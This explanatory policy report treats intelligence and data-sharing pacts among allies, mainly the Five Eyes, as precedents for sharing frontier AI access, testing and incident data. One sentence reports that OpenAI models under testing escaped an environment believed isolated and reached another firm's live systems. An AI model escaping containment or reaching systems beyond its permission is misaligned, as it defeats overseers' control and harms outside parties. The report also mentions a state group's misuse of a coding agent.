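# Intelligence and data sharing pacts among allies as precedents for sharing frontier AI access

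## What allies share and why the terms are unequal

Allied states have exchanged intelligence under standing agreements since the Second World War, and over the past few decades they have also shared fingerprints, criminal records and airline bookings. One partner usually holds far more information than the others, and the rules tend to favor it. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now raise a similar question. If one country's companies hold the strongest models, on what terms will its allies get to use them, test them and learn of their failures? In June 2026, G7 leaders discussed one part of this, giving "trusted partners" access to American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

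Among allies, the country with the models is the United States. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the think tank Center for a New American Security, puts 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China, whose companies have also built virtually all of the top-ranked models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the term "AI middle power" for a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but still has some say over how companies deploy models there. France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models in those countries, though with too little computing power to count as frontier developers. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American.)

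### Using a model, testing it, hearing when it fails

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer, and can remove its safeguards with some further training. Partly for that reason, and partly to protect their business, the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models and sell hosted access instead. Customers send requests over the internet and receive only the answers. Because the model stays on the provider's computers, the provider can log each request, refuse it, or close the account. In June 2026, a US export-control order led the developer Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide, which it could not have done if customers had held copies of the weights.

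*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a middle course, a joint AI project of the United States and its allies that could distribute its model in two ways. The project could run one central service for users in every member state, or it could transfer the model to a licensed body in each state to serve users there. An ally whose licensed body held the weights could keep the service running through a dispute, though it would presumably stop receiving new versions.

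Allies also get access to models one at a time. In July 2026, a European Commission spokesperson said the EU had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber but was still talking to Anthropic about its Mythos model, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Testing a model often requires more access than a paying customer gets. Pre-release evaluation, for example, tests a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before the developer releases it. The most important government bodies for this work are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. To measure the most each model could do, they compared it with American models running without their system-level safeguards. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the exercise and points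 out that the figures therefore do not apply to the American models as companies ordinarily serve them.

A government can allow an ally to use a model and still object to the ally testing it early. The US government had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models before release, but reversed that decision by October 2026, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The EU's AI Office has a legal right to evaluate general-purpose models, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the developers themselves as reluctant to let it in because it is also their regulator. An ally shut out of the testing might settle for the results, which are easy to copy. But the results can also show exactly where a model's safeguards fail, so the tester has reason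 to be careful about who receives them.

The remaining item is incident data, meaning reports of harm, misuse, security breaches or dangerous behaviour involving an AI system. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations, and published an account in November. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, during a test with reduced safeguards, had escaped what the company believed was an isolated environment and reached the live systems of another firm, Hugging Face. Much of the evidence in such cases is in the developer's logs, so an ally with no arrangement for early notice has to wait for the company's announcement. But allies hold incident data too, since a bank in Sydney or a hospital in Lyon may be the first to notice a problem.

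### Why one side sets more of the terms

In an asymmetric sharing arrangement, one side holds most of what the other needs and so has more say over the terms. Figures on this imbalance are rare, but some exist for intelligence sharing. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025) cites a 2017 report that the United States supplied 90 percent of the intelligence shared with Australia in the Five Eyes partnership, and a 2016 study that put the American share of South Korea's signals and imagery intelligence on North Korea at 85 percent.

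In return, the smaller partners contribute intelligence and expertise. South Korea provides intelligence from human sources. Australia monitors communications in its own region, and an Australian defence study found that the United States does not duplicate this work. Estonia's intelligence service has many Russian speakers and long experience of watching Russia. The United States would find each of these contributions slow or expensive to replace, which matters more to the bargain than the volume of material.

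A simple model of bargaining shows why. Each side has a fallback, meaning what it could get with no deal, and will not accept less. Whatever the deal adds beyond the two fallbacks is the gain from agreeing. If the sides are equally patient and equally skilled, a natural guess is that they split this gain in half:

a side's share = its own fallback + ½ × (total value with a deal − both fallbacks)

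Suppose a provider country and an ally together get 100 units of value a year from the provider's models if they agree on hosted access. Without an agreement, the provider gets 50 from its home market and other customers, and the ally gets 10 from an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. The agreement therefore adds 40. If they split that gain equally, the provider ends up with 70 and the ally with 30. The provider can take its share as money, a right to monitor use, a limit on what the ally does with the model, or a favour in another field.

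| Situation | Provider's fallback | Ally's fallback | Gain from agreeing | Provider ends with | Ally ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Ally can run a better open-weight model | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Provider depends more on foreign customers | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Ally has let its own capacity lapse | 50 | 0 | 50 | 75 | 25 |

The numbers are invented, but there is evidence on how good an ally's fallback is. CAISI estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged that another, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open-weight model at its release but still behind the leading American systems. Kimi K3, which came soon after, reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated break-in to a corporate network, against 28.5 for the leading American models. How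 good the fallback is depends heavily on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much defensive work, such as sorting security logs or deciding which software to patch first, does not need a frontier model. An ally is in a weaker position if it wants to find unknown flaws in its software before an attacker does.

An ally can improve its fallback by building domestic infrastructure to run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Competing at the frontier would cost far more. On the trend they cite, a single large training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. In the table, an ally that raises its fallback by 20 units gains only 10 in better terms, so it has to justify any cost above 10 as insurance against being cut off. That insurance is incomplete, because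 by CNAS's count more than three-fifths of the national AI projects it tracks disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company.

Allies can also increase what the provider would lose by cutting them off. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes a long cut-off unattractive to them. But the "provider" in the model is two parties, a company that loses the sales and a government that makes the decision, which helps to explain why the June 2026 order went ahead anyway. Allies may have more leverage if they supply something the government itself would not want to lose. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, gives the example of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines every maker of advanced chips needs.

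How long such leverage lasts is uncertain. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawing on a June 2026 workshop, warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once before providers find other suppliers. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more pressure the US government feels to reproduce at home what it supplies.

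Allies tend to overlook the last row of the table when a deal is going well. During the Second World War, Australia concentrated on analysing patterns in Japanese radio traffic and left much of the codebreaking to the United States. Byman notes that when the Americans temporarily pulled back from the Pacific after the war, Australia had little capacity to do that work itself. A division of labour that suits both partners at first can leave the smaller one with worse terms when they next negotiate. A government that builds its cyber defences around one hosted model runs the same risk.

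The model assumes that both sides expect the deal to hold, but the Stanford memo reports that other countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner. An ally that doubts the provider's promise will value the deal less and keep paying for alternatives, which leaves less for the two sides to divide. The provider can therefore gain by making its promise harder to break.

Of the three kinds of AI sharing, model access is probably the most unequal. Evaluation is less unequal, because a skilled ally can run a capable testing body for tens of millions of dollars a year and do work that the provider values. Incident data may be the least unequal, because every country that uses the models will produce some.

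### What each legal form makes enforceable

A treaty is the most formal promise a state can make. It binds the state under international law, and if one party breaches it, the other may claim redress or suspend its own obligations, though it will seldom find a court with jurisdiction. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. An executive agreement also binds the country internationally, but the president concludes it without that vote, sometimes under authority Congress has given in advance. CLOUD Act agreements, which let each state's investigators request data directly from companies in the other, are executive agreements. Presidents have withdrawn from both treaties and executive agreements without a vote of Congress. A binding text mainly gives an ally notice before the other side withdraws, and makes leaving without notice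 a public breach.

A memorandum of understanding ranks below these. In it, two ministries or agencies record what they intend to do, normally in wording chosen to avoid legal duties. Some intelligence relationships rest on a memorandum and others only on informal agency practice. Even the 1946 UKUSA agreement, the founding text of the Five Eyes, was signed by military officers rather than ministers. If one partner stops sharing under a memorandum or an informal practice, the other can only complain or withhold its own material. These arrangements last because each agency wants to keep receiving the other's reports.

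A customer with a contract can sue a company for damages if the service stops, but Woodward and Rogoyski observe that customers usually have no contractual remedy when the company's government ordered it to stop. A government can give such an order with little formality. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the June order was a letter requiring one company to obtain a licence.

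Frontier AI is harder to share by treaty because private firms own the models. A treaty could commit the US government not to block a sale, but it would not oblige any company to make one unless Congress also passed a law. An ally that wants dependable access needs both a promise from the US government and a compatible contract with the developer.

### Three precedents and their working parts

The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, grew out of British and American cooperation during the Second World War. Its members share intercepted communications and methods of collecting them. Under its rules, whoever produced a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it.

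The Visa Waiver Program lets citizens of selected countries visit the United States for up to 90 days without a visa. The US government now requires those countries to sign an Enhanced Border Security Partnership, an agreement on access to their national databases.

A passenger name record is the booking data an airline holds on a traveller, such as itinerary, contact details and payment. The United States has required these records for flights from Europe since the attacks of September 2001. European judges and legislators have more than once made governments renegotiate the agreements that allow the transfers.

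These pacts have five parts in common and differ in almost everything else. An agreement on frontier models would need all five. Admission rules set which states may join and what they must do first. The exchange is what each side gives and receives. Limits on use define what a recipient may do with the material, including whether it may pass it to another agency, company or country (onward sharing). Review is how a court, a parliament or the partners themselves check that everyone keeps to those limits. Cut-off rules set who may stop the sharing, on what grounds and after how much notice.

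## How the Five Eyes control who sees what

The United States and Britain first formalised their codebreaking partnership in 1943, and in late 1945 President Truman authorised the armed services to continue it in peacetime. His one-sentence memorandum, reproduced in *Forging a Democratic Decision Advantage* (von Stein and Miner, 2023), let them "extend, modify or discontinue" the collaboration as American interests required. The two countries signed a fuller agreement, now known as UKUSA, on 5 March 1946 but did not acknowledge it until 2010. According to Open Rights Group's *Global surveillance* (2020), even some prime ministers did not know it existed.

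### The UKUSA agreement, clause by clause

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has released several of the early texts. NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945) contains the draft of 1 November 1945, which has twelve clauses. NSA's *New UKUSA Agreement* (1955) contains a thirteen-clause revision that negotiators from NSA and GCHQ, its British counterpart, informally agreed on in October 1956. They preferred amending the old text to negotiating a new one, and most of the terms carried over.

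The agreement covers communications intelligence, which is what the agencies learn by intercepting and studying foreign messages. The two sides exchange six kinds of product: intercepted traffic, documents and equipment, analysis of traffic patterns, codebreaking, translations, and information about how foreign communications networks operate. Either side may withhold a product only if it asks for an exception and the other agrees. An appendix to the 1956 text requires them to supply raw traffic and finished reports "continuously, currently, and without request".

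Methods and techniques are also shared by default, but either side may withhold one when its "special interests" require. It need only notify the other and describe what it is withholding, in as much detail as it thinks will convey the significance. This extra freedom makes sense because the loss of one report may do little harm, while an exposed method can stop working against every target at once. An agreement on AI would probably need a similar distinction between a model's answers, which are like products, and its weights and training techniques, which are like methods.

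Neither side may deal with a third party on communications intelligence until the other agrees. It may then carry out the agreed action through any channel it chooses, but it must share the results with the other side. The 1945 draft forbade either side to reveal the agreement to any third party, while the 1956 text allowed this if both sides consented.

The Dominions, the self-governing countries of the British Empire, were neither parties nor third parties. London had to keep Washington informed of its arrangements with them. Washington could deal with Australia or New Zealand only through London or with London's approval, but it needed only to hear London's views before dealing with Canada. Any Dominion that took part had to follow the rules on third parties, security and commercial use. The smaller members accepted obligations under an agreement they had not signed and had no formal power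 to amend. NSA's *BRUSA Final Report* (1953) records that American and British officials worked out new appendices at a conference that year, then sought Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agreement to some parts. A country that joins an AI pact after two larger partners have drafted it could find itself in the same position.

The 1945 draft required both sides to follow identical security regulations, which the two boards overseeing signals intelligence would write and review together. The American board approved release to American recipients, and the London board approved release to British recipients and to the Dominions other than Canada. Either board could approve a Canadian recipient, but release to a third party needed approval from both. Neither side could, without the other's consent, give intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially.

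Under the last substantive clause, the parties can amend the agreement, or end part of it, only by mutual consent. Either can end the whole agreement at any time by giving notice, and the text sets no minimum notice period. On paper, then, a partner unhappy with one provision had to accept it, persuade the other side to change it, or threaten to end the entire exchange.

### What is binding and what rests on practice

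The 1956 negotiators reworded the first clause to commit the United States and Britain as a whole, not only the agencies on the two boards. But the text has no procedure for settling disputes and no penalty for a breach. The negotiators also decided not to "over-formalise" technical arrangements and to keep making them by exchanging signals and letters. The two agency directors could settle these matters without going back to the boards, and much of the daily working relationship developed this way.

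The current terms of the UKUSA agreement remain secret. Appendices dating up to 1961 came out only after the campaign group Privacy International sued for them. The lawsuit also produced the 1961 General Security Agreement between Britain and the United States, made through an exchange of letters between the British ambassador and the US secretary of state. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) concludes that this was probably an executive agreement based on the president's own powers. The group could not tell whether the State Department considered it legally binding at the time.

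The 1961 letters contain a rare public example of the third-party rule, under which a recipient may not pass shared material to another state without the provider's consent. They also commit the recipient to protect the material about as well as the provider does and to use it only for the purpose given. An annex extends the controls to private contractors. Firms owned or influenced by a third country could not normally receive classified contracts, although the government releasing the information could make an exception.

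The best-known promise among the Five Eyes, not to spy on one another, is a matter of practice and appears in none of the twelve clauses of the 1945 draft. The draft excludes the communications of the United States and the British Commonwealth from its definition of "foreign" communications, which keeps them out of the exchange but does not forbid anyone to intercept them. An internal NSA text, made public in The Guardian's *Collection, processing and dissemination of allied communications* (2013), describes the promise as an understanding that developed later. According to that text, each government also reserved the right to act alone against the other's citizens when its national interest required. The paragraph is marked as closed to foreign readers, including the allies it concerns.

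### Second parties, third parties and wider circles

NSA calls its partners in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand second parties, and other foreign services that work with it third parties. In the 1956 definitions, a third party was anyone outside the United States and the Commonwealth, so the distinction depended on constitutional ties more than skill or reliability. But Commonwealth membership was not enough for full collaboration. Canada, Australia and New Zealand each gave London formal assurances and accepted its handling regulations in full, and London agreed to consult Washington before approaching any other Commonwealth country. NSA's press statement for the 2010 release gives the dates of the agreement's extension as 1948 for Canada and 1956 for Australia and New Zealand.

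Security also came first in dealings with third parties. In a declassified plan for negotiating an agreement with a country whose name NSA has blacked out, American officials wanted assurances that the country's service would meet minimum security standards already used in the United States.

Press reports describe two wider circles, and the United States has recently organised another group, as Byman explains.

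| Circle | Members beyond the Five Eyes | Character |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Eyes | Denmark, France, Netherlands, Norway | Known from press reports, less institutionalised |
| Fourteen Eyes | The four above, plus Belgium, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden | Known from press reports, less institutionalised |
| Framework Intelligence Group | Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Spain | Set up to ease the release of Secret-level information |

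There is no public rule for how a state moves from one circle to another. After the 2013 reports that the United States had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, Germany sought its own no-spying agreement but did not get one. Japan has made more progress, gaining practical access without a change in formal status. Officials using the main US network for Secret material can now mark a document for Japan from a drop-down menu, much as they can for the Five Eyes. Partners have also reduced access informally, suspending some kinds of sharing without expelling anyone.

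Larger groups of allies usually receive less detailed intelligence. Each additional member increases the risk that a spy or a leak will expose a source, so providers share only what they would entrust to the member they trust least. Members of a large AI pact would have the same reason to withhold detail, especially about test results.

### One report, from interception to an allied reader

Suppose an American station intercepts a call in which two foreign officials discuss a shipment of missile parts. Under the UKUSA default, the raw recording may go to GCHQ before anyone writes it up. An NSA analyst then writes a report with one paragraph on the shipment, one on the officials and their phones, and one on how NSA got into the network.

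The analyst marks each paragraph separately. "REL TO", followed by a list of countries, means American officials may release the paragraph to those countries. "REL TO USA, FVEY" covers all five partners, while "REL TO USA, AUS, GBR" leaves out Canada and New Zealand. "NOFORN" means no foreign national may see the paragraph. In this case the analyst might mark the first paragraph for all five countries, the second for Australia and Britain, and the third NOFORN. A reader in Canberra would then get the first two paragraphs, and a reader in Ottawa would get only the first.

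These markings apply originator control, the producer's right to decide who sees a report. Everyone who later handles the report follows them. An American officer who wants to show Australia one paragraph of an NSA report has to ask NSA. Under Intelligence Community Directive 403, the main US policy on foreign disclosure, the originating agency decides, and US guidance calls for an answer within seven working days. One official told Byman that it could take a day or a month. NSA may refuse, remove the marking, or write a "tearline", a version that leaves out the sensitive details. When a report draws on several agencies, each may have to agree.

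Once the report reaches Canberra, the third-party rule applies. If the Australian reader wants to warn Japan, Australia must first ask NSA, which can consent, offer a vaguer version, or contact Japan directly. Allies with no sharing agreement between them often have to send information through Washington anyway. If an Australian analyst uses the American paragraph in an Australian assessment, the restriction should still apply to that material.

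Labels can also block the country that supplied the information. One foreign intelligence official told Byman that material their service had given to the Five Eyes later came back marked NOFORN. Oversharing is harder to detect, because a provider cannot see what happens to a document inside an ally's offices. The provider depends on the ally's staff to follow the label and on the ally's government to report a breach.

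### What the smaller partners bring, and what it buys them

In the 1940s Britain was in some ways the stronger partner, because its codebreakers had more experience and its empire gave it listening sites that the Americans could not reach. Von Stein and Miner count roughly 100 British intercept stations by the end of the First World War. The partners' locations are still an advantage. GCHQ has monitored the Middle East from Cyprus, according to Statewatch's *National Archive publishes details of the 1946 UKUSA agreement for first time*. New Zealand covers the South Pacific and parts of Southeast Asia. Because the partners are spread across time zones, they can also pass tasks between them around the clock.

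Some allies have embassies in places where the United States has little or no official presence, such as Iran and North Korea. They also provide staff and language skills, the latter of which Byman calls a particular American weakness. The Five Eyes exchange liaison officers and jointly run important sites. One is Pine Gap in central Australia, from which the United States controls surveillance satellites. In 1998, the United States and Australia extended the Pine Gap agreement for ten years, after which it stays in force until either country ends it. The United States has published the extension but not the original 1966 agreement, which Australia has published.

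These contributions give the smaller partners some influence, though the United States spends far more than they do. A senior British intelligence official told Byman that the US intelligence budget exceeds those of Britain's defence ministry, armed forces, aid programme, Foreign Office and intelligence agencies combined. In August 2013 the Guardian reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the United States had paid GCHQ at least £100 million over three years. The money helped to fund work at GCHQ's station at Bude in Cornwall, among other things. Internal papers showed that GCHQ officials worried about whether they were meeting the NSA's expectations. The payments came to about £33 million a year, when Britain was spending roughly £2 billion a year on its intelligence agencies, so they probably did more to shape GCHQ's priorities than to keep it running.

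The early texts show a similar inequality for Australia. In the 1950s the signals intelligence centre in Melbourne had an integrated British, Australian and New Zealand staff, and GCHQ controlled its technical work. NSA decided which of the centre's tasks counted as shared. NSA and Melbourne were supposed to exchange everything on those tasks, but in special circumstances either could withhold material at its own discretion. Washington and London, by contrast, each needed the other's consent to withhold a product.

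Dependence also makes it hard to check what the stronger partner provides. Some South Koreans claim that the United States knowingly gave Seoul false intelligence that North Korea had sold nuclear material to Libya, when the seller was Pakistan. Whether or not the claim is true, South Korea had too few satellites and intercepts of its own to challenge American findings, and concern about selective sharing helped persuade it to expand both. An ally that receives only a summary of a model's test results would face a similar problem, unless it could rerun some of the tests.

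### Where control fails

Markings do little to stop someone who decides to ignore them. All five countries have suffered serious security lapses, from the Soviet spies known as the Cambridge Five in Britain to Aldrich Ames in the United States. Snowden's leak in 2013 reportedly included material from other Five Eyes members and reduced the intelligence those members could produce. Senior officials can also break the rules, and the country that provided the intelligence then has few remedies. In 2017, for example, President Trump disclosed Israeli information about Syria. According to Byman, cooperation recovered after almost all such episodes.

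A more ordinary failure occurs when nobody ever attaches the restriction. In September 2002, American officials detained Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria, while he was changing planes in New York. They held him for 12 days and then sent him to Syria, where he spent almost a year in prison and was tortured by interrogators.

In 2006, a Canadian commission of inquiry under Justice Dennis O'Connor found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had given American agencies inaccurate information about Arar. The police had also asked US customs to put Arar and his wife on a watch list, describing them without any basis as Islamic extremists suspected of links to al-Qaeda. They had broken their own policy by handing over their entire investigation database without caveats, which are written limits on how shared information may be used. O'Connor concluded that the Americans had very likely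 relied on Canadian information when they removed Arar, but found no evidence that Canadian officials had taken part in that decision. The US government declined to take part in the inquiry. Canada apologised in 2007 and paid Arar C$10.5 million.

Caveats would have required the Americans to ask Canada before using the material to deport someone. The Americans might have ignored them, but by omitting them, Canada gave up its clearest chance to object before the harm occurred. Caveats also could not have corrected the false description of Arar. The commission therefore called for checks on accuracy and reliability as well as on use, and recommended that Canada never share information when there is a credible risk that it will contribute to torture.

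The third-party rule can protect people like Arar by stopping sensitive information from spreading, but it can also keep that information from the people who investigate abuse. Privacy International reports that some governments count their own oversight bodies as third parties, so a parliamentary committee or an inspector needs a foreign agency's consent to see what that agency supplied. The group suggests an explicit exception to let oversight bodies in both countries review shared material. Such an exception would be much easier to write into a new AI agreement than to add to an old intelligence one.

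In 2014 and 2015 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases against Britain's intelligence agencies, examined British access to communications that the NSA had collected. Liberty, Privacy International and other groups had brought the complaints. During the case the government disclosed a summary of its internal rules, which allowed the agencies to ask for raw intercepts only if they already had a warrant covering the communications, or if a warrant was not feasible and the request did not deliberately evade British law.

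The tribunal ruled in December 2014 that the arrangements were lawful now that the public knew of these safeguards. In February 2015 it added that, before the disclosure, they had breached the European Convention on Human Rights. This was the tribunal's first ruling against an intelligence agency in its fifteen-year history, but the sharing continued because the disclosure had already made it lawful. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights also found, by 12 votes to 5, that Britain's rules on receiving foreign intelligence did not violate the convention. The tribunal could make the British government disclose some of its own rules, but it had no power over how the NSA collected the material or what the NSA chose to send.

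### Why officials withhold more than their leaders want

In a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Byman examines why useful intelligence can fail to reach an ally. The study draws on more than 35 off-the-record interviews with current and former officials and experts. Byman groups the obstacles into five kinds: distrust, allies' fear of dependence, concern about security, incompatible systems, and bureaucracy.

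The bureaucratic obstacles are perhaps the most surprising, because official policy favours sharing. Under Directive 403, agencies are supposed to keep restrictive markings to a minimum. But officers risk punishment for releasing too much and almost nothing for marking a harmless document NOFORN. Later reviewers can also stop a release that a general has ordered. One foreign officer said that "some guy in tennis shoes" sees a missing label "and kills it". Reforms can also make sharing harder. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States brought its agencies together in joint centres. An allied officer who had once needed one agency's permission to read a report now needed every agency's, so the strictest agency prevailed.

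Computer systems also cause delays. Only some let an official select an allied country from a menu, and files often cannot move between countries' networks. One Five Eyes official said that sharing often works better at the Top Secret level than at the lower Secret level, because signals intelligence agencies built their connections decades ago.

There is a serious case for caution. A leak can get a human source killed or ruin a technical system worth billions of dollars, and the agency that runs the source usually understands that risk best. China and Russia have skilled services that are trying to place agents inside Western ones, which al-Qaeda had little chance of doing. Many of the allies best placed to watch China and Russia are also their easiest targets. Russia, for example, has repeatedly penetrated Polish intelligence since the Cold War. Restrictions have also helped build trust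 in the past. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States doubted Australia's security and kept intercepts from much of its cabinet, but Australia later became a full partner.

Byman concludes that the United States should accept more risk and use NOFORN less often with allies outside the Five Eyes. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Byman asked interviewees mainly about problems, and notes that most of them also valued the existing exchange. He also notes that nobody can measure what more sharing would have achieved. Allied officials notice refusals but cannot see the leaks those refusals may have prevented. The finding about incentives is more convincing, because it explains why senior officials' repeated orders to share more have changed so little. A US official deciding whether an ally may see a model's test results would probably face the same lopsided penalties.

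Byman also proposes starting with low-risk subjects such as climate security, where officials can work out procedures before they exchange anything more dangerous. For AI, that could mean sharing reports of routine misuse before details of how to defeat a safeguard.

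## How allies cut off intelligence sharing

No court can order a government to keep sending intelligence to an ally. Formally, a UKUSA partner acting alone can only end the whole exchange, but in practice a partner with a grievance sends less. It can remove the useful details from reports, leave a country off the list of permitted readers, stop covering one subject, or stop sharing altogether. It does not have to announce the cut or prove that the other side broke a rule.

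Sending less also costs the sender something, because the other side may respond in kind. A government that wants to change an ally's behaviour gains from a cut only if, roughly:

(chance of a concession × its value) + value of the warning to other allies > monthly cost × months the cut lasts

The sender's monthly loss is whatever the ally withholds in return, plus any damage to relations with other partners. The sender loses less by cutting only part of the flow, since it can protect the exchanges it needs most. The formula does not fit governments that withhold intelligence because they object to what the recipient will do with it, and would withhold it even with no hope of a concession.

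### New Zealand, 1985 to 2009

David Lange's Labour government, elected in July 1984, barred ships from New Zealand's ports if they were nuclear-powered or if there was no confirmation that they carried no nuclear weapons. The US Navy would not confirm or deny whether its ships carried such weapons, and on 4 February 1985 New Zealand turned away the destroyer USS Buchanan. Three weeks later, the secret White House statement *United States Policy toward the New Zealand Government* (1985) curtailed military and other ties under ANZUS, the security alliance of Australia, New Zealand and the United States, until New Zealand changed its policy. The statement ruled out economic sanctions and said that "the door remains open".

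Secretary of State George Shultz told President Reagan in a memo, now in the Reagan Library, that these measures were unlikely in themselves to change New Zealand's policy. He mainly wanted to make a port ban less attractive to allies whose harbours mattered more. Cronic's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* describes particular concern about Australia. But too harsh a response might also have upset Australia, and Shultz warned against "petulance". The guidelines attached to the memo cancelled exercises and visits, let training already under way finish, and put off any decision on agreements to exchange data.

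*Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* (Filer, 2019) gives the best account of the cuts to signals intelligence. It draws on a draft history by the first director of the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), New Zealand's signals intelligence agency. Some powerful people in Washington wanted to end intelligence ties completely. The director of the NSA, Lieutenant General Faurer, argued against damaging the five-nation arrangements, and the United States settled for a large reduction. Research that Filer cites found that the NSA asked the other Five Eyes members to remove American content from what they gave New Zealand. Originator control thus let the United States also restrict what New Zealand received from the other three governments.

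New Zealand's GCSB kept sharing its own intercepts with allies. One of its stations intercepted 165,174 messages in the 1985/86 reporting year, from targets that included the Soviet Union, Japan and France. After French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland in July 1985, New Zealand could still ask the NSA and GCHQ to monitor telephones in Paris. Filer's more detailed evidence contradicts Cronic's claim that the United States stopped sharing intelligence altogether. Time's report from the period, *A Rise in the Temperature*, lists only "some intelligence sharing" among the cuts.

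The New Zealand government gave the GCSB more money and staff, and in 1987 decided to build a satellite interception station at Waihopai, partly to depend less on other countries. The station opened in September 1989, more than four years after the cut. Even then New Zealand was not self-sufficient. The GCSB acknowledged during the dispute that it could not do the work alone if it lost all American help with collection.

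The United States and New Zealand fully restored their intelligence relationship on 29 August 2009, according to a leaked American cable reported by RNZ (2010), although New Zealand had not repealed its nuclear ban. The cable, a briefing for Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, advised her to mention the restoration in private but treat it as a "no comment" issue with the media (NZ Herald). Clinton had already told a press conference in October 2009 that sharing was resuming. "Fully restored" probably overstates the change, because a January 2006 cable describes Prime Minister Helen Clark as valuing the existing intelligence relationship very highly.

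### Ukraine, March 2025

Ukraine has no alliance treaty with the United States, but American intelligence had warned it of Russian attacks for three years. In late February 2025, Presidents Trump and Zelenskyy quarrelled on television in the Oval Office. The United States then paused military aid, and on 5 March it restricted intelligence sharing. CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed the suspension that day and promised to work with Ukraine on lifting it, according to Ukrinform's *US intel chief confirms end of pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine*.

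On 11 March, at talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States agreed to resume aid and intelligence sharing. The Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms* dates the official confirmation to 12 March. The pause lasted about a week.

During the pause, Just Security, a publication on law and national security, wrote that its scope was unclear and expressed hope that officials had exempted warnings of imminent strikes. Those warnings let Ukraine activate air defences and send civilians to shelter, so even a brief gap could lead to deaths. The United States had stopped sending weapons at the same time, so although the intelligence pause looks like a very effective threat, nobody can say how much it contributed to Ukraine's concession.

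In October 2026, Ukrainian officials said the United States appeared to have stopped sharing some kinds of key intelligence, and they blamed the Pentagon (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*). Within days, Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied any pause (Euronews, 2026, *Rubio denies there was any pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine*). The CIA director had announced the 2025 cut, but if the Ukrainian officials were right, Ukraine had to infer the 2026 cut from the intelligence it stopped receiving.

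### Threats over Huawei and a British court case

Threatening to cut intelligence sharing can have fewer drawbacks for a government than actually cutting it. In March 2019 the US ambassador to Germany, Richard Grenell, wrote to the German economy minister about Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. He warned that if Germany let Huawei help build its 5G networks, intelligence sharing would continue but not at the same level, according to Mobile World Live. Grenell argued that Chinese equipment could expose confidential exchanges between defence partners. On that reasoning, sharing less would be a precaution as well as a punishment, which made the threat more believable. The threat also caused annoyance in Germany, where a politician from Chancellor Merkel's party replied that the country needed no "tips from US ambassadors", DW reported. Germany did not reach a deal with its operators on removing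 Huawei from the core of their 5G networks until 2024.

Britain received similar warnings but still allowed Huawei a limited role in January 2020. In July it reversed that decision and told operators to remove the company's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The government said new American sanctions had cut Huawei off from US chip technology, making its future products harder to vouch for. Those sanctions were an export control, the same kind of instrument that shut off Anthropic's models in June 2026, and they seem to have influenced Britain more than the warnings about intelligence did. No reduction in intelligence sharing with either country became public.

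The other threat arose from a lawsuit. Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain and was held at Guantánamo Bay, said interrogators had tortured him. His lawyers asked the English courts for documents to help in his defence. The dispute came to centre on seven paragraphs summarising what American agencies had told Britain about his treatment. American officials warned that publishing them could make the United States reconsider what it shared, and the Foreign Office told the Court of Appeal that publication might make intelligence sharing less productive, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Mutual confidentiality between intelligence services trumped by open justice requirements* (2010).

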